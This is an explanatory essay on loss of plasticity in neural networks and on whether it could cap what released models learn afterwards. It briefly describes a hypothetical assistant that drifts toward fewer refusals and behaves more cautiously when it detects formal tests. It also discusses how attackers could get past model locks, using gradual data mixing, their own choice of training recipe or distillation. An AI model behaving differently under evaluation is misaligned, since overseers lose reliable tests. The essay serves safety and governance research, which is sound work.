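# Loss of plasticity in neural networks as a deliberate limit on further learning

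## What is loss of plasticity, and why might anyone want it?

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a neural network's ability to learn from new data, caused by its own earlier training. After very long training, or training on data that keep changing, a network may need more examples than it once did to learn a new task, or may stop improving at a level that a fresh network would pass. Researchers nearly always treat this as a fault to repair, since most of them want systems that keep learning. But people who test AI systems for danger have some reason to want a system that stays about as capable as it was when they tested it. This raises the question of whether a developer could cause loss of plasticity on purpose and use it as a capability ceiling, a limit on what a model can come to do through further learning.

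### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. A language model takes in text split into word fragments, called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is a number that measures how far, on average over the data, these predictions are from the right answers. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small.

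The usual way to search is gradient descent. For a small batch of examples, a computer runs the network forwards to get predictions, then works backwards through it to find the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Every weight then moves a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

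Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\nabla L$ for its gradient. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training is slow if $\eta$ is too small, and the steps overshoot and the loss may rise if it is too large. In practice, an optimiser such as the widely used AdamW adjusts the steps using a running record of past gradients, called the optimiser state. Training therefore produces an optimiser state as well as the weights. Running a trained network needs only the forward half of the procedure.

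Large models are trained in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, usually far less of it, to suit a particular job or standard of conduct. In reinforcement learning, the system has no right answers to copy. It acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. Much of the research on loss of plasticity comes from reinforcement learning, where the system largely produces its own data, so the data change whenever its behaviour does.

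### Plasticity and forgetting

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data within a fixed training budget. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, build their study on the same idea, and the budget matters more than it might seem to. A worn network has the same architecture as a fresh one, so if some setting of the weights solves the new task for the fresh network, the same setting would solve it for the worn one. The trouble is that gradient descent, starting from where earlier training left the weights, does not get there in time. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) makes this the reason for setting aside the classical measures of a model's complexity, which ask whether a suitable function exists and ignore whether a given search method can find it. The paper's own definition is

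$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\left[\ell(\theta_t^{*})\right]$$

where $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps of training, $\ell$ is the loss on a new learning problem drawn at random, $\theta_t^{*}$ is the weights that the optimiser reaches on that problem when it starts from $\theta_t$, and $b$ is the loss of some simple baseline. The change in plasticity over the whole of training is $\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{P}(\theta_0)$, which is negative when things have got worse. Suppose fresh weights end at an average loss of 0.2 on the new problems and the trained weights end at 0.5. The difference is −0.3, whatever the baseline.

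Plasticity in this sense depends on the training recipe as well as the weights. The choice of optimiser, its learning rate and the number of steps all affect $\theta_t^{*}$, so a network that learns badly under one recipe may learn well under another. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use loss of plasticity as a barrier, because the people it is meant to stop can choose their own recipe. Loss of plasticity may also be temporary. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the weights may enter a region where optimisation is slow and later leave it.

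Definitions also differ in what they compare the network with. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, finds no unified definition in the literature and offers a general one that covers several existing ones. Some definitions compare the trained network with a freshly initialised one, while others track a single network over time. The choice makes a large difference for a language model, because its knowledge from pretraining may let it learn a new skill far faster than a freshly initialised network would, even after losing some plasticity. Someone who deliberately limits a model's further learning cares about how it compares with the same model before the limit.

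Catastrophic forgetting differs from loss of plasticity: the network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. A network that forgets French while learning German at full speed has forgotten catastrophically but lost no plasticity. Researchers call the tension between keeping old knowledge and learning new things the stability-plasticity dilemma, because weight changes that add new knowledge tend to damage the old. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) notes that transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, needs plasticity but not stable memory. An attacker who fine-tunes a public model for one harmful purpose is in much the same position, since forgetting would hardly slow them down.

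Researchers use the phrase "loss of plasticity" for two problems. A network may become unable to reduce its loss on new training data, or it may fit those data well enough but do worse on examples it has not seen. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) calls the first a loss of trainability and the second a loss of generalisability. If training no longer changes the weights effectively, performance on unseen data also suffers, but a network can lose generalisability while its weights still update normally. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) associates lost trainability with long sequences of unrelated tasks, and lost generalisability with warm starts, in which training begins from already trained weights instead of random ones.

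Generalisation suffers much more on some tasks than on others. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) trained a small image network on 100 tasks in sequence, each with the pixels of handwritten characters scrambled in a new order, and its test accuracy dropped by only about 10%. The paper also trained T5-small, a small language model, on one cipher after another. After 50 ciphers, the model's score for overlap with the correct text had fallen to 20% on unseen examples.

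Trainability, a model's ability to fit its training data, is the sense of plasticity that matters most for a limit on further learning. Poor generalisation would keep a malicious user from teaching the model a flexible skill, but a model that can still fit its training data can still memorise, and a fixed list of laboratory steps might be all the user wants it to learn.

### Measuring it

Nobody can yet measure a network's plasticity by inspecting its weights. *AltNet* (2025) explains that researchers have found several things that accompany its loss, such as inactive units and growing weights, but have not identified the underlying cause, so they train the network on something and use its performance as a proxy.

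One method scores the network on each new task in a sequence as the task arrives. It needs no extra training, but it works only if the tasks are equally hard. Otherwise, a poor result on the fortieth task might just mean that the task is difficult. Artificial sequences such as the scrambled pixels are useful partly because every task is equally hard for a simple network without earlier training.

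Real text offers no such guarantee, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the other method, a held-out probing task. Their models trained on eight languages in turn, from English and Chinese through to Russian, with 5 billion tokens of each. After each full cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and discarded it, so the main model never trained on Vietnamese. They chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the other eight languages, which limits how much a model can carry over. They also reset the optimiser at the start of each task, so any decline must come from the weights, not from the optimiser's stale record of old gradients.

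During each probe the researchers measured the loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps and took the area under the resulting curve (AUC). A small area means that the loss fell early. They then expressed the area after cycle $k$ as a percentage change from the area after the first cycle:

$$100 \times \left(\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_k}{\mathrm{AUC}_1} - 1\right)$$

They treat a rising value as a sign of lost plasticity, but transfer between languages also affects the value. Practice with other languages helps a model somewhat with Vietnamese, and a model that starts the probe ahead gets a smaller area even if it learns no faster from there. A model could therefore lose some plasticity without the value rising, as long as transfer lowers the value more than the lost plasticity raises it.

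Each method uses a single training recipe, which the experimenter fixes in advance. This is reasonable when the experimenter wants the network to learn, but the result is much weaker evidence when someone else will do the training and can try anything.

### Why evaluations expire

The motive for limiting a model's further learning comes from how developers and governments test AI systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the current routine in four steps: train the model, freeze its weights, evaluate it, and deploy it. Freezing gets little attention, but the value of the evaluation depends on it. If an institute tests whether a model can give meaningful help with a biological weapon, its report stays true until the developer releases a new version, because the model doesn't change after the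 test.

To show what can happen when a model keeps learning from its users, the Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and then updates its weights whenever people accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers talk to it about software vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and over six months it becomes more expert in exploiting them. Other users, most of them harmless people in a hurry, object when it refuses a request, and it gradually learns to refuse less. It may even learn to recognize formal tests and behave more cautiously during them. None of this requires an attacker. As the Initiative points out, the testers evaluated a fixed product, but people are using a model that keeps changing.

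Repeating the tests is not enough, because a model that learns from everything may also learn from being tested. The Initiative lists other possible responses, none of them fully developed. A regulator could require that a deployed model stay within some measurable distance of its tested state and be evaluated again if it moves too far. Or it could require developers to separate the stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from the plastic ones that learn. A capability ceiling would be similar, but it would slow the model's drift or make it harder, whereas a distance limit only detects it. Even so, a ceiling would not fully solve the problem, since a model may need very little learning to start refusing less often.

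In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still fairly far off. As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have released a model whose weights change as people use it, though, as the Initiative also noted, companies disclose little about how often they update their models. Research has moved closer to such a model. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan et al., November 2026) presents a language model that adjusts its own weights. In the test, as Stephen Downes (2026) describes it in a commentary on the paper, the model was given a broken version of itself and had to work out which of 27 billion parameters to change to repair it. Performance after the repair improved with model size.

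Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The two explain this in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. An undated essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, argues that models that learn by updating their weights may be nearer than people commonly assume, and that this matters for alignment research that assumes frozen weights.

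Deployed systems already change in more limited ways. Customers can adapt some commercial models through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small layers of new, trainable weights to a frozen base. Google offers this for its Gemini models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer. Systems can also improve without any change to their weights. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, models play an obscure board game repeatedly and keep notes. Benjamin Ou of Epoch AI reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Limiting what the weights can learn would not prevent this kind of improvement.

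The argument applies most immediately to open weights, which are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to run or train. A developer who keeps the weights private can simply leave them frozen, so any built-in limit on learning has to be weighed against that option. Publishing the weights removes it. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, observe that anyone can then adapt the model to new domains or remove its restrictions, often for a fraction of the original training cost. An evaluation done before release can therefore be out of date on the day the model is published.

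### Stunting and its calibration

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "stunting" for making an AI system safe by limiting its abilities. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* classes stunting as a method of capability control, which limits what a system can do rather than shaping its goals. One way to stunt a system is to restrict its information, though Bostrom warned that a strong AI might infer a great deal from very little.

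The main difficulty Bostrom sees with stunting is calibrating it. Too much makes the system useless, while too little leaves it unsafe, because it might be able to improve itself until nobody can control it. There may or may not be a wide range in between where the system is both useful and safe.

A ceiling on learning changes this problem without removing it. The model keeps the abilities it had at release, which testers can examine, and the ceiling limits only what it can learn afterwards. The model is therefore still useful at release, provided the method itself does no damage. The developer now has to decide how much further learning to permit. The model must be able to learn enough to take in new facts and for engineers to correct its faults, but that may also be enough for it to learn a dangerous skill. The reading group's organiser asked whether it helps that an AI has many separate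 capabilities, each at its own level. One participant thought this made a targeted intervention harder; another thought that having so many things to adjust made the right amount easier to find. Ordinary loss of plasticity does not obviously allow such separate adjustments, since nobody designed it to single out dangerous subjects.

The summary also raises a more general objection to capability control, that it works only for a while, because someone less careful may build an unconstrained system that overtakes the constrained one. This is a fair objection to relying on a ceiling permanently, but a weaker one to using a ceiling while evaluators work out something better.

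Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use ordinary loss of plasticity as a deliberate limit on further learning. A search of preprints from June 2025 onward returned seven papers on loss of plasticity, and all of them treat it as a defect. The search could have missed suggestions in blog or forum posts. The nearest published work is on model locking, which changes a model so that it runs as before but is harder to train further. Its methods build in that resistance directly instead of relying on long training to produce it.

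### Three tests for a ceiling

Any such proposal has to answer three questions. Does the ceiling hold? What does it cost? Can it be undone?

Whether it holds depends on who is pushing. Resistance that would contain CodeBot's slow drift, under a training procedure that the developer controls, might give way within hours to an engineer who wants to break it. For the harder case Sakamoto and colleagues supply a usable measure, the locking factor: how many times more it costs to adapt the locked model than the original to the same performance. For a given task, let $C_{\text{orig}}(p)$ be the lowest cost at which anyone can bring the original model up to performance $p$, and $C_{\text{lock}}(p)$ the lowest cost of doing the same with the locked one. The lock has factor $\kappa$, a number greater than 1, if

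$$\frac{C_{\text{lock}}(p)}{C_{\text{orig}}(p)} \ge \kappa$$

for every task and every level of performance. The unit is GPU-hours, the time that the attacker's processors must run. If the original model takes 100 GPU-hours to fine-tune for some purpose and the locked one takes 1,000, the factor for that purpose is 10.

The locking factor compares the budgets needed to reach the same result, whereas plasticity experiments usually compare the results reached on the same budget. A small gap at the end of a probe doesn't show whether the model needs only a few more steps to catch up or ten times as many. The locking factor is also defined by the smallest budget needed under any strategy the attacker could carry out, including the search for a good learning rate or batch size. An experiment that tries only standard fine-tuning can therefore overstate the factor.

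No lock can be arbitrarily strong, because an attacker with enough money can pretrain an equivalent model from scratch or use distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce the locked one's outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues put these two costs at the same order of magnitude and accept that no defence withstands an attacker who can pay them. If rebuilding the model would take a million GPU-hours, the factor for the 100-hour job above cannot go much beyond 10,000.

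The same definition partly limits the drawbacks of a ceiling by requiring the locked model's loss on every downstream task to stay within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the original's. This excludes a model that learns nothing because it has been ruined. But the definition doesn't limit the resources a developer can use to make the lock. It also counts making harmless fine-tuning harder as success, since the factor must hold for any task, so the lock would hinder hospitals and hobbyists as well as attackers.

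A developer who later finds a fault in the model would want to remove the limit on learning, correct the fault and restore the limit, but must prevent other people from using the same method. Sakamoto and colleagues note that the locking factor compares single adaptations, while attackers can cooperate. Once one of them recovers an unlocked model and distributes it, the rest can fine-tune that copy with no more than the usual effort.

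## How have networks been seen to lose the ability to learn?

Psychologists found signs of plasticity loss before machine-learning researchers did. In the early 2000s, several groups trained small neural networks on a set of examples, then added more examples and continued training. The networks made larger errors on the later examples than on the original ones, even when the researchers controlled for how long the network had trained on each. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, but treat the results only as hints because the networks were shallow and weren't trained with today's most popular methods.

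The main experiments on modern networks date from 2017 to 2024. They differ in what was done to the network and, more problematically, in what was measured afterwards. Some found a loss of trainability, while others found only a loss of generalisability.

### Warm starts

A company that collects new data every day could save a lot of computing by updating yesterday's model instead of training a new one. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested how this affects accuracy. In the basic experiment, they randomly split a set of training images in half, trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, and then trained it on the full set. They trained a second network from random weights on the full set. They then tested both networks on images they had kept out of training.

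Since the split was random, the second stage brought more data but no change of subject. One would expect the first stage to help, or at worst to do nothing. Both networks did end up fitting their training images about equally well. On the held-back images, though, the warm-started network usually did worse:

| Model and optimiser | Images | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, warm start |
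|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 39.6% |

ResNet-18 is an 18-layer image network. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is plain gradient descent on small batches, and Adam is a close relative of AdamW. Logistic regression has no hidden layers and its loss surface is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent moves toward the same lowest point wherever it starts. That is probably why the warm start barely hurt it.

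The warm-started networks still learned from the added images. With Adam on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 scored 70.5% after training on the first half of the data and 74.4% after training on all of it, roughly half the improvement the extra images could have given. Ash and Adams saved copies of a network every five epochs during the first stage (an epoch is one pass through the data) and found that even a few epochs on half the images lowered the final score. The gap between warm-started networks and those trained from scratch shrank when the first stage used a larger share of the data. It grew when images arrived in a long stream of small batches and the network resumed training from its existing weights after each one.

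They also tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in both stages to see whether any would close the gap. Some warm-started networks did match the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights bore little resemblance to the weights they had started from. Warm-starting would therefore save the company with daily data little time. Someone trying to get past a ceiling could still benefit from this result, because it shows that with the right settings the earlier training did not prevent a network from doing as well as a fresh one.

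Another of their experiments is closer to fine-tuning. They trained a network on one collection of images and then on some fraction of a different collection. The warm start often helped when that fraction was small, and became a disadvantage only as the new data became plentiful. If the two collections were very different, a random start was sometimes better however much new data there was. People who fine-tune a public model for a harmful purpose usually have little data, and a warm start tends to help when data is scarce.

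In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on four pairs of dataset and architecture to find out what makes the first stage harmful. They varied its size from 10% of the data to all of it, and replaced up to half of the labels with random ones. The second stage always used the complete dataset with correct labels. They gave smaller first stages more epochs so that every network received the same number of updates, and they reset the optimiser between stages. Smaller and noisier first stages led to lower final test accuracy, and the two effects added to each other. The dataset mattered more than the architecture.

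The warm-started networks reached near-perfect accuracy on their training data throughout. Lee and colleagues then tried several methods that other researchers had designed to keep networks trainable. These made the networks fit the training data faster but did not improve their test scores, so the warm-start gap is a loss of generalisability rather than trainability.

Such experiments are easy to misread without a fresh network for comparison. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) trained ResNet-18 on 10% of its data for 1,000 epochs and then on the full set, with and without dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. Dropout raised the warm-started network's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, but it also raised the fresh network's accuracy by 10.1 points, so nearly all of the gap between them remained.

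### The primacy bias

Reinforcement-learning agents often store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, so early experience gets used more than late experience. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that agents overfit to early experience and then learn less from what comes later. They took the name from psychology, where it refers to people's tendency to give too much weight to the first facts they hear.

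Nikishin and colleagues also tested an extreme case of the bias, in which an agent was trained to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agent used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Normally both networks receive one update for each step the robot takes. The researchers instead let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then returned to normal training. After almost a million further steps, the agent had still not recovered.

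Bad data might fully explain why an agent stops improving, since a robot that keeps falling over never sees what good running looks like. Researchers tested this with an agent that did badly because it made nine updates per step. They gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same algorithm but random weights, which improved rapidly and came close to the best possible score. The experience was good enough to learn from, but the old agent's networks had been unable to use it. This is some of the best evidence that the fault lies in the trained weights.

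The bias grew with the number of updates per step. Nikishin and colleagues inferred its size from how much an agent gained when they periodically reset some or all of its weights but kept the replay buffer. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the robot-control agent's score. At four updates per step, they improved the score of an agent playing Atari video games by over 40%. Resets also helped more when the training targets were noisier. On some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, the robot-control agent succeeded without resets.

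The claim that a heavily primed agent never recovers now looks too strong. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming test on a simpler task, in which a robot finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 samples and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. Agents with more priming took longer to start learning, and many did start, but others got stuck. This shows that failure within one training budget need not be permanent. It doesn't prove that the four-legged robot would eventually have run, because the finger task was easier and its agents had ten times as much initial data.

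Hussing and colleagues also dispute that overfitting explains the failure. An agent that had merely overfitted would accurately estimate future reward on its training data, but the critic's estimates were far too high even there, and the agent often had to unlearn them before it could make progress. When the researchers changed the critic so that its internal values stayed small, the agent began learning immediately after priming. If they are right, much of the damage came from a fault particular to agents that learn from their own estimates of future reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on text involves no such estimates, so heavy priming might do much less damage to a language model.

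Both studies measured the reward an agent earned, which depends on whether its networks can fit new data, whether they generalise, and whether the agent explores enough to find anything worth learning. The experiment with the second-hand replay buffer removes much of the concern about exploration, but neither study separates trainability from generalisability as clearly as the warm-start experiments do.

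### Critical learning periods

Children born with cataracts may never see well through the affected eye if surgery comes too late. Kittens that spend their early weeks with one eye closed show a similar deficit. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) tested the effect of comparable early deprivation on an image classifier.

In one experiment, researchers blurred the CIFAR-10 photographs by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They trained a network on the blurred photographs for varying numbers of epochs, then on sharp ones for 160 more. A comparison network trained only on sharp photographs, also for 160 epochs, so the first network had just as much good data and at least as much training. Even so, if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the first network's final accuracy was much lower, with up to three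 times as many errors.

To find out when the network was most vulnerable, they applied the blur for only 40 epochs and varied the starting point. The blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, midway through the network's fastest improvement. Blur that began much later did little or no harm. Researchers saw a similar pattern in kittens when they closed one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

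Some kinds of flawed data early in training did no lasting damage. Achille and colleagues initially trained one network on upside-down photographs and another on permuted labels, and both recovered quickly once the data became normal. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less lasting damage than blurring them, although noise seems much worse. Their explanation is that the network learns nothing from noise, but learns from blurred photographs that pictures have no fine detail.

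The damage was greater in deeper networks. A stronger penalty on large weights made the critical period longer and less sharp. A critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, though over a longer time. The effect therefore can't be due only to the main experiment's steadily falling learning rate, which made networks learn in smaller steps if they first saw sharp pictures late in training. Critical periods also appeared with Adam, with ResNet-18, and with a simple network that classified handwritten digits.

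*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) extended the comparison with eyesight. The network received the left and right parts of each photograph through separate pathways, and one part was blurred at first. After a short deficit and then 180 epochs of normal training, the units that combined the two pathways responded only to the side that had been sharp from the start. Again, longer deficits and deeper networks led to more lasting harm.

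Of all these effects, the critical period looks most like a capability ceiling, because it impairs one particular ability and more ordinary training didn't restore it. But these experiments measured accuracy on test images, so they don't show that the networks had become unable to fit new data, and no one tried hard to undo the damage. The networks had also never properly acquired the ability, so the experiments didn't test whether a model can become skilled and then be prevented from learning more. The harmless changes, such as permuting the labels, may be more relevant to misuse. Teaching a capable model to use its existing knowledge for a new purpose seems more like permuting the labels than blurring the images, though this is only an analogy.

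### Thousands of tasks in a row

Warm starts and early blur involve a single change of data. Dohare and colleagues tested what happens when the data keeps changing. They used 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks that each involved telling two categories apart. The first task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the network went through the training images 250 times before moving on. The tasks were equally hard on average, so scores can be compared across them.

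Accuracy, averaged over 30 runs with different task orders, fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. The final figure is about the level of a linear network, which has a single layer of weights between the pixels and the answer. Random guessing would score 50%, so the network was still learning something, but its extra layers added almost nothing. The learning rate affected when the decline began but did not prevent it. At smaller learning rates, accuracy rose over the first few tasks before it fell.

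*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) added a test closer to ordinary practice. The researchers trained an 18-layer residual network to recognise five of the categories in CIFAR-100, then ten, then fifteen, up to all 100, and kept training it on the old categories along with the new. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same categories. The continually trained network was ahead up to about 40 categories, because its earlier training helped. After that it fell behind, and at 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower.

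This experiment is effectively a warm start repeated 19 times, and it shows how slowly the harm can build up. Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to matter little when a network learns only a few tasks, as in fine-tuning. This is a problem for using it as a ceiling on further learning, because an attacker brings only one new task. The developer would have to cause the loss of plasticity before release by training the network on a very long series of tasks, and the model would still have to be useful afterward.

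Researchers also used a test that needed less computation, which let them vary the conditions. For each task, they scrambled the pixels of 60,000 handwritten digits in a new random order and showed the network every image once, for up to 800 tasks. Small networks lost the most ability to learn, but even one with 10,000 units per layer lost some over 150 tasks. The decline occurred whether the scrambling changed every 10,000 images or every million.

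Several popular techniques made matters worse. The decline was catastrophic with Adam. Normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, improved early performance but then led to a steeper fall. Dropout at a typical strength increased the loss of plasticity. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, was the most useful standard protection, but it worked only over a narrow range of strengths. Dohare and colleagues also propose a method that continually resets a few little-used units, and it eliminated the decline in these experiments.

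They believe that their networks mostly lost trainability, the ability to optimise new objectives. However, their ImageNet and CIFAR-100 scores come from test images, so those scores alone can't confirm it. A cleaner test gives every image a random label, so that there is no pattern to discover and the network can succeed only by memorising. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou gave a four-layer network one set of random labels after another for the same handwritten digits. At first it memorised them all, but after 50 tasks its accuracy on the training data was no better than chance.

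If a developer could produce that condition in a model that still worked, it would be a real obstacle to misuse. But the condition is far from inevitable. In the same study, ResNet-18 with an L2 penalty kept almost perfect training accuracy on random labels for two harder photo datasets. The four-layer network failed as fast with the penalty as without it.

### Agents in a changing world

Dohare and colleagues also looked for the effect in reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to move forward, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that developers have also used to train language models from human feedback. Every 2 million steps they changed the friction of the floor, so the ant had to learn to walk again. The ant did well until the first change, then did worse and worse.

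Next they kept the friction constant, so that only the ant's own behaviour changed the data. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed every attempt. Researchers who use these simulations typically stop at around 3 million steps, which may be why few had noticed the collapse. The performance of two other simulated robots, a hopper and a walker, also declined when training continued for up to 100 million steps.

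With constant friction, the collapse involves forgetting as well as loss of plasticity, a distinction Dohare and colleagues make. The agent had once walked well, so it must have forgotten how, and it then failed to relearn. For a developer, this means the training that makes a model unable to learn may also destroy what it already does well. The optimiser, Adam, caused part of the decline. Its usual settings allowed sudden, very large updates, and different settings made the decline less severe but did not stop it.

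In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues trained an agent on Atari games. The agent, Rainbow, combines several improvements to an earlier game-playing system, DQN. It played five games in rotation, for 20 million frames at a time, and the researchers did not reset its weights or replay buffer between games. It did fairly well the first time it played a game, but on each return it learned more slowly and usually finished with a lower score. In some games it eventually stopped improving at all. The pattern was the same with ten games and with visits of 10 million or 50 million frames, and DQN also declined.

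Abbas and colleagues compared Rainbow with an imaginary agent that starts afresh at every visit to a game. They did not run this agent, but took Rainbow's score from its first visit to each game and repeated it for all the later ones. This is reasonable as long as a fresh start would give about the same result each time. Each curve averages only five runs because the experiments were so large, taking up to 2 billion frames and 50 days. They say that their results demonstrate how such agents can fail but do not prove that they always will.

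Their scores reflect both forgetting and loss of plasticity, since an agent that returns to a game has forgotten how to play it. But they also recorded how far the weights moved. On the tenth visit to the game *Alien*, Rainbow's weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, although its loss was still large. For an agent that had played only *Alien* for the same number of frames, the figure was 75%. A network that makes large errors but hardly changes in response has lost trainability, so the weight changes are stronger evidence than the game scores.

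### Abrupt and gradual change

Abbas and colleagues also tried a milder change of task, rotating Rainbow through the modes of one Atari game at a time, which differ slightly in their rules. In *Breakout*, Rainbow declined much as before, mainly in modes that gave the player new ways to control the ball. In *Space Invaders*, it kept its performance in every mode but one. In *Freeway*, it recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and beat its earlier scores. The similarity of the tasks evidently matters, but the researchers found it hard to predict which tasks would count as similar.

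Liu and Mou take this further and argue that abrupt change causes much of the loss. In the random-label experiment they replaced each jump between tasks with a series of small steps. If $y_{\text{old}}$ is the old label for an image, $y_{\text{new}}$ the new one and $u$ an even spread over all the possible labels, the network trains on

$$y(\alpha) = \begin{cases}(1-2\alpha)\,y_{\text{old}} + 2\alpha\,u & 0 \le \alpha \le \tfrac12\\[2pt](2\alpha-1)\,y_{\text{new}} + (2-2\alpha)\,u & \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1\end{cases}$$

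while $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The old label fades until every answer is equally likely, and then the new label fades in. With a sudden switch, accuracy had dropped sharply after 20 tasks. Changing $\alpha$ by 0.5 at a time helped somewhat. When it changed by 0.02, so that each switch took 50 steps, the network kept almost perfect accuracy throughout. They found the same order in their cipher experiment with T5-small, where they gradually mixed examples of the next cipher into the current one.

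They also offer a proof that gradient descent can carry a network to a very different task through many small changes. The loss can be pictured as a landscape, with the network's weights at the bottom of a valley. If the task changes slightly, the valley moves slightly, so the weights are still inside it and gradient descent takes them to the new bottom. However, the proof assumes that each new landscape is the old one after a small stretch or rotation. This guarantees a nearby solution as good as the last one, which real tasks may not have.

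There is some evidence that gradual change does not always prevent loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues built a very small prediction problem in which the input changes one bit at a time, and the error still rose with all six of the common activation functions they tried (an activation function determines how a unit responds to its input). Their network had only five hidden units and was trained to match one with 100, so it could only approximate the solution, and the best approximation kept changing. That may be why gradual change did not protect it.

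An attacker who chooses the training recipe also chooses the order of the data. Even if a developer used abrupt changes in the data to reduce a network's plasticity, the attacker could start with data similar to what the network already handles and gradually mix in their own. Liu and Mou tested gradual changes on networks trained that way from the beginning, so their results don't establish whether this would work on a network that has already lost its plasticity.

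## What goes wrong inside a network that stops learning?

A network learns a new task only if gradients reach its weights, the resulting changes are large enough relative to the weights' existing size, and those changes move the outputs in a direction that helps with the task. Researchers have found networks that fail at each of these points, often at several together. Some of these failures are far easier to undo than others, so anyone who wants to use them to limit further learning needs to know which kind they have.

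### Dormant units

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Most of this research uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a unit with one input $x$, weight $w$ and bias $b$, the sum is $z = wx + b$ and the output is $h = \max(0, z)$. The gradient for the weight is then

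$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \cdot \mathbb{1}[z > 0] \cdot x$$

where the middle factor, the slope of the ReLU, is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Suppose $w = 0.5$, $b = -2$, and every $x$ in the data lies between 0 and 1. Then $z$ is always between −2 and −1.5, so the middle factor is zero on every example. The gradient is zero however large the network's error is. The bias gets no gradient either, so gradient descent leaves the unit exactly as it was. If $x$ comes from an earlier layer, changes in that layer may eventually make $z$ positive again. A unit in the first layer receives only the data, so it has no such chance unless the data change.

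Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure inactivity with a score. They take a unit's mean absolute activity over the data and divide it by the average for its layer of $H$ units:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

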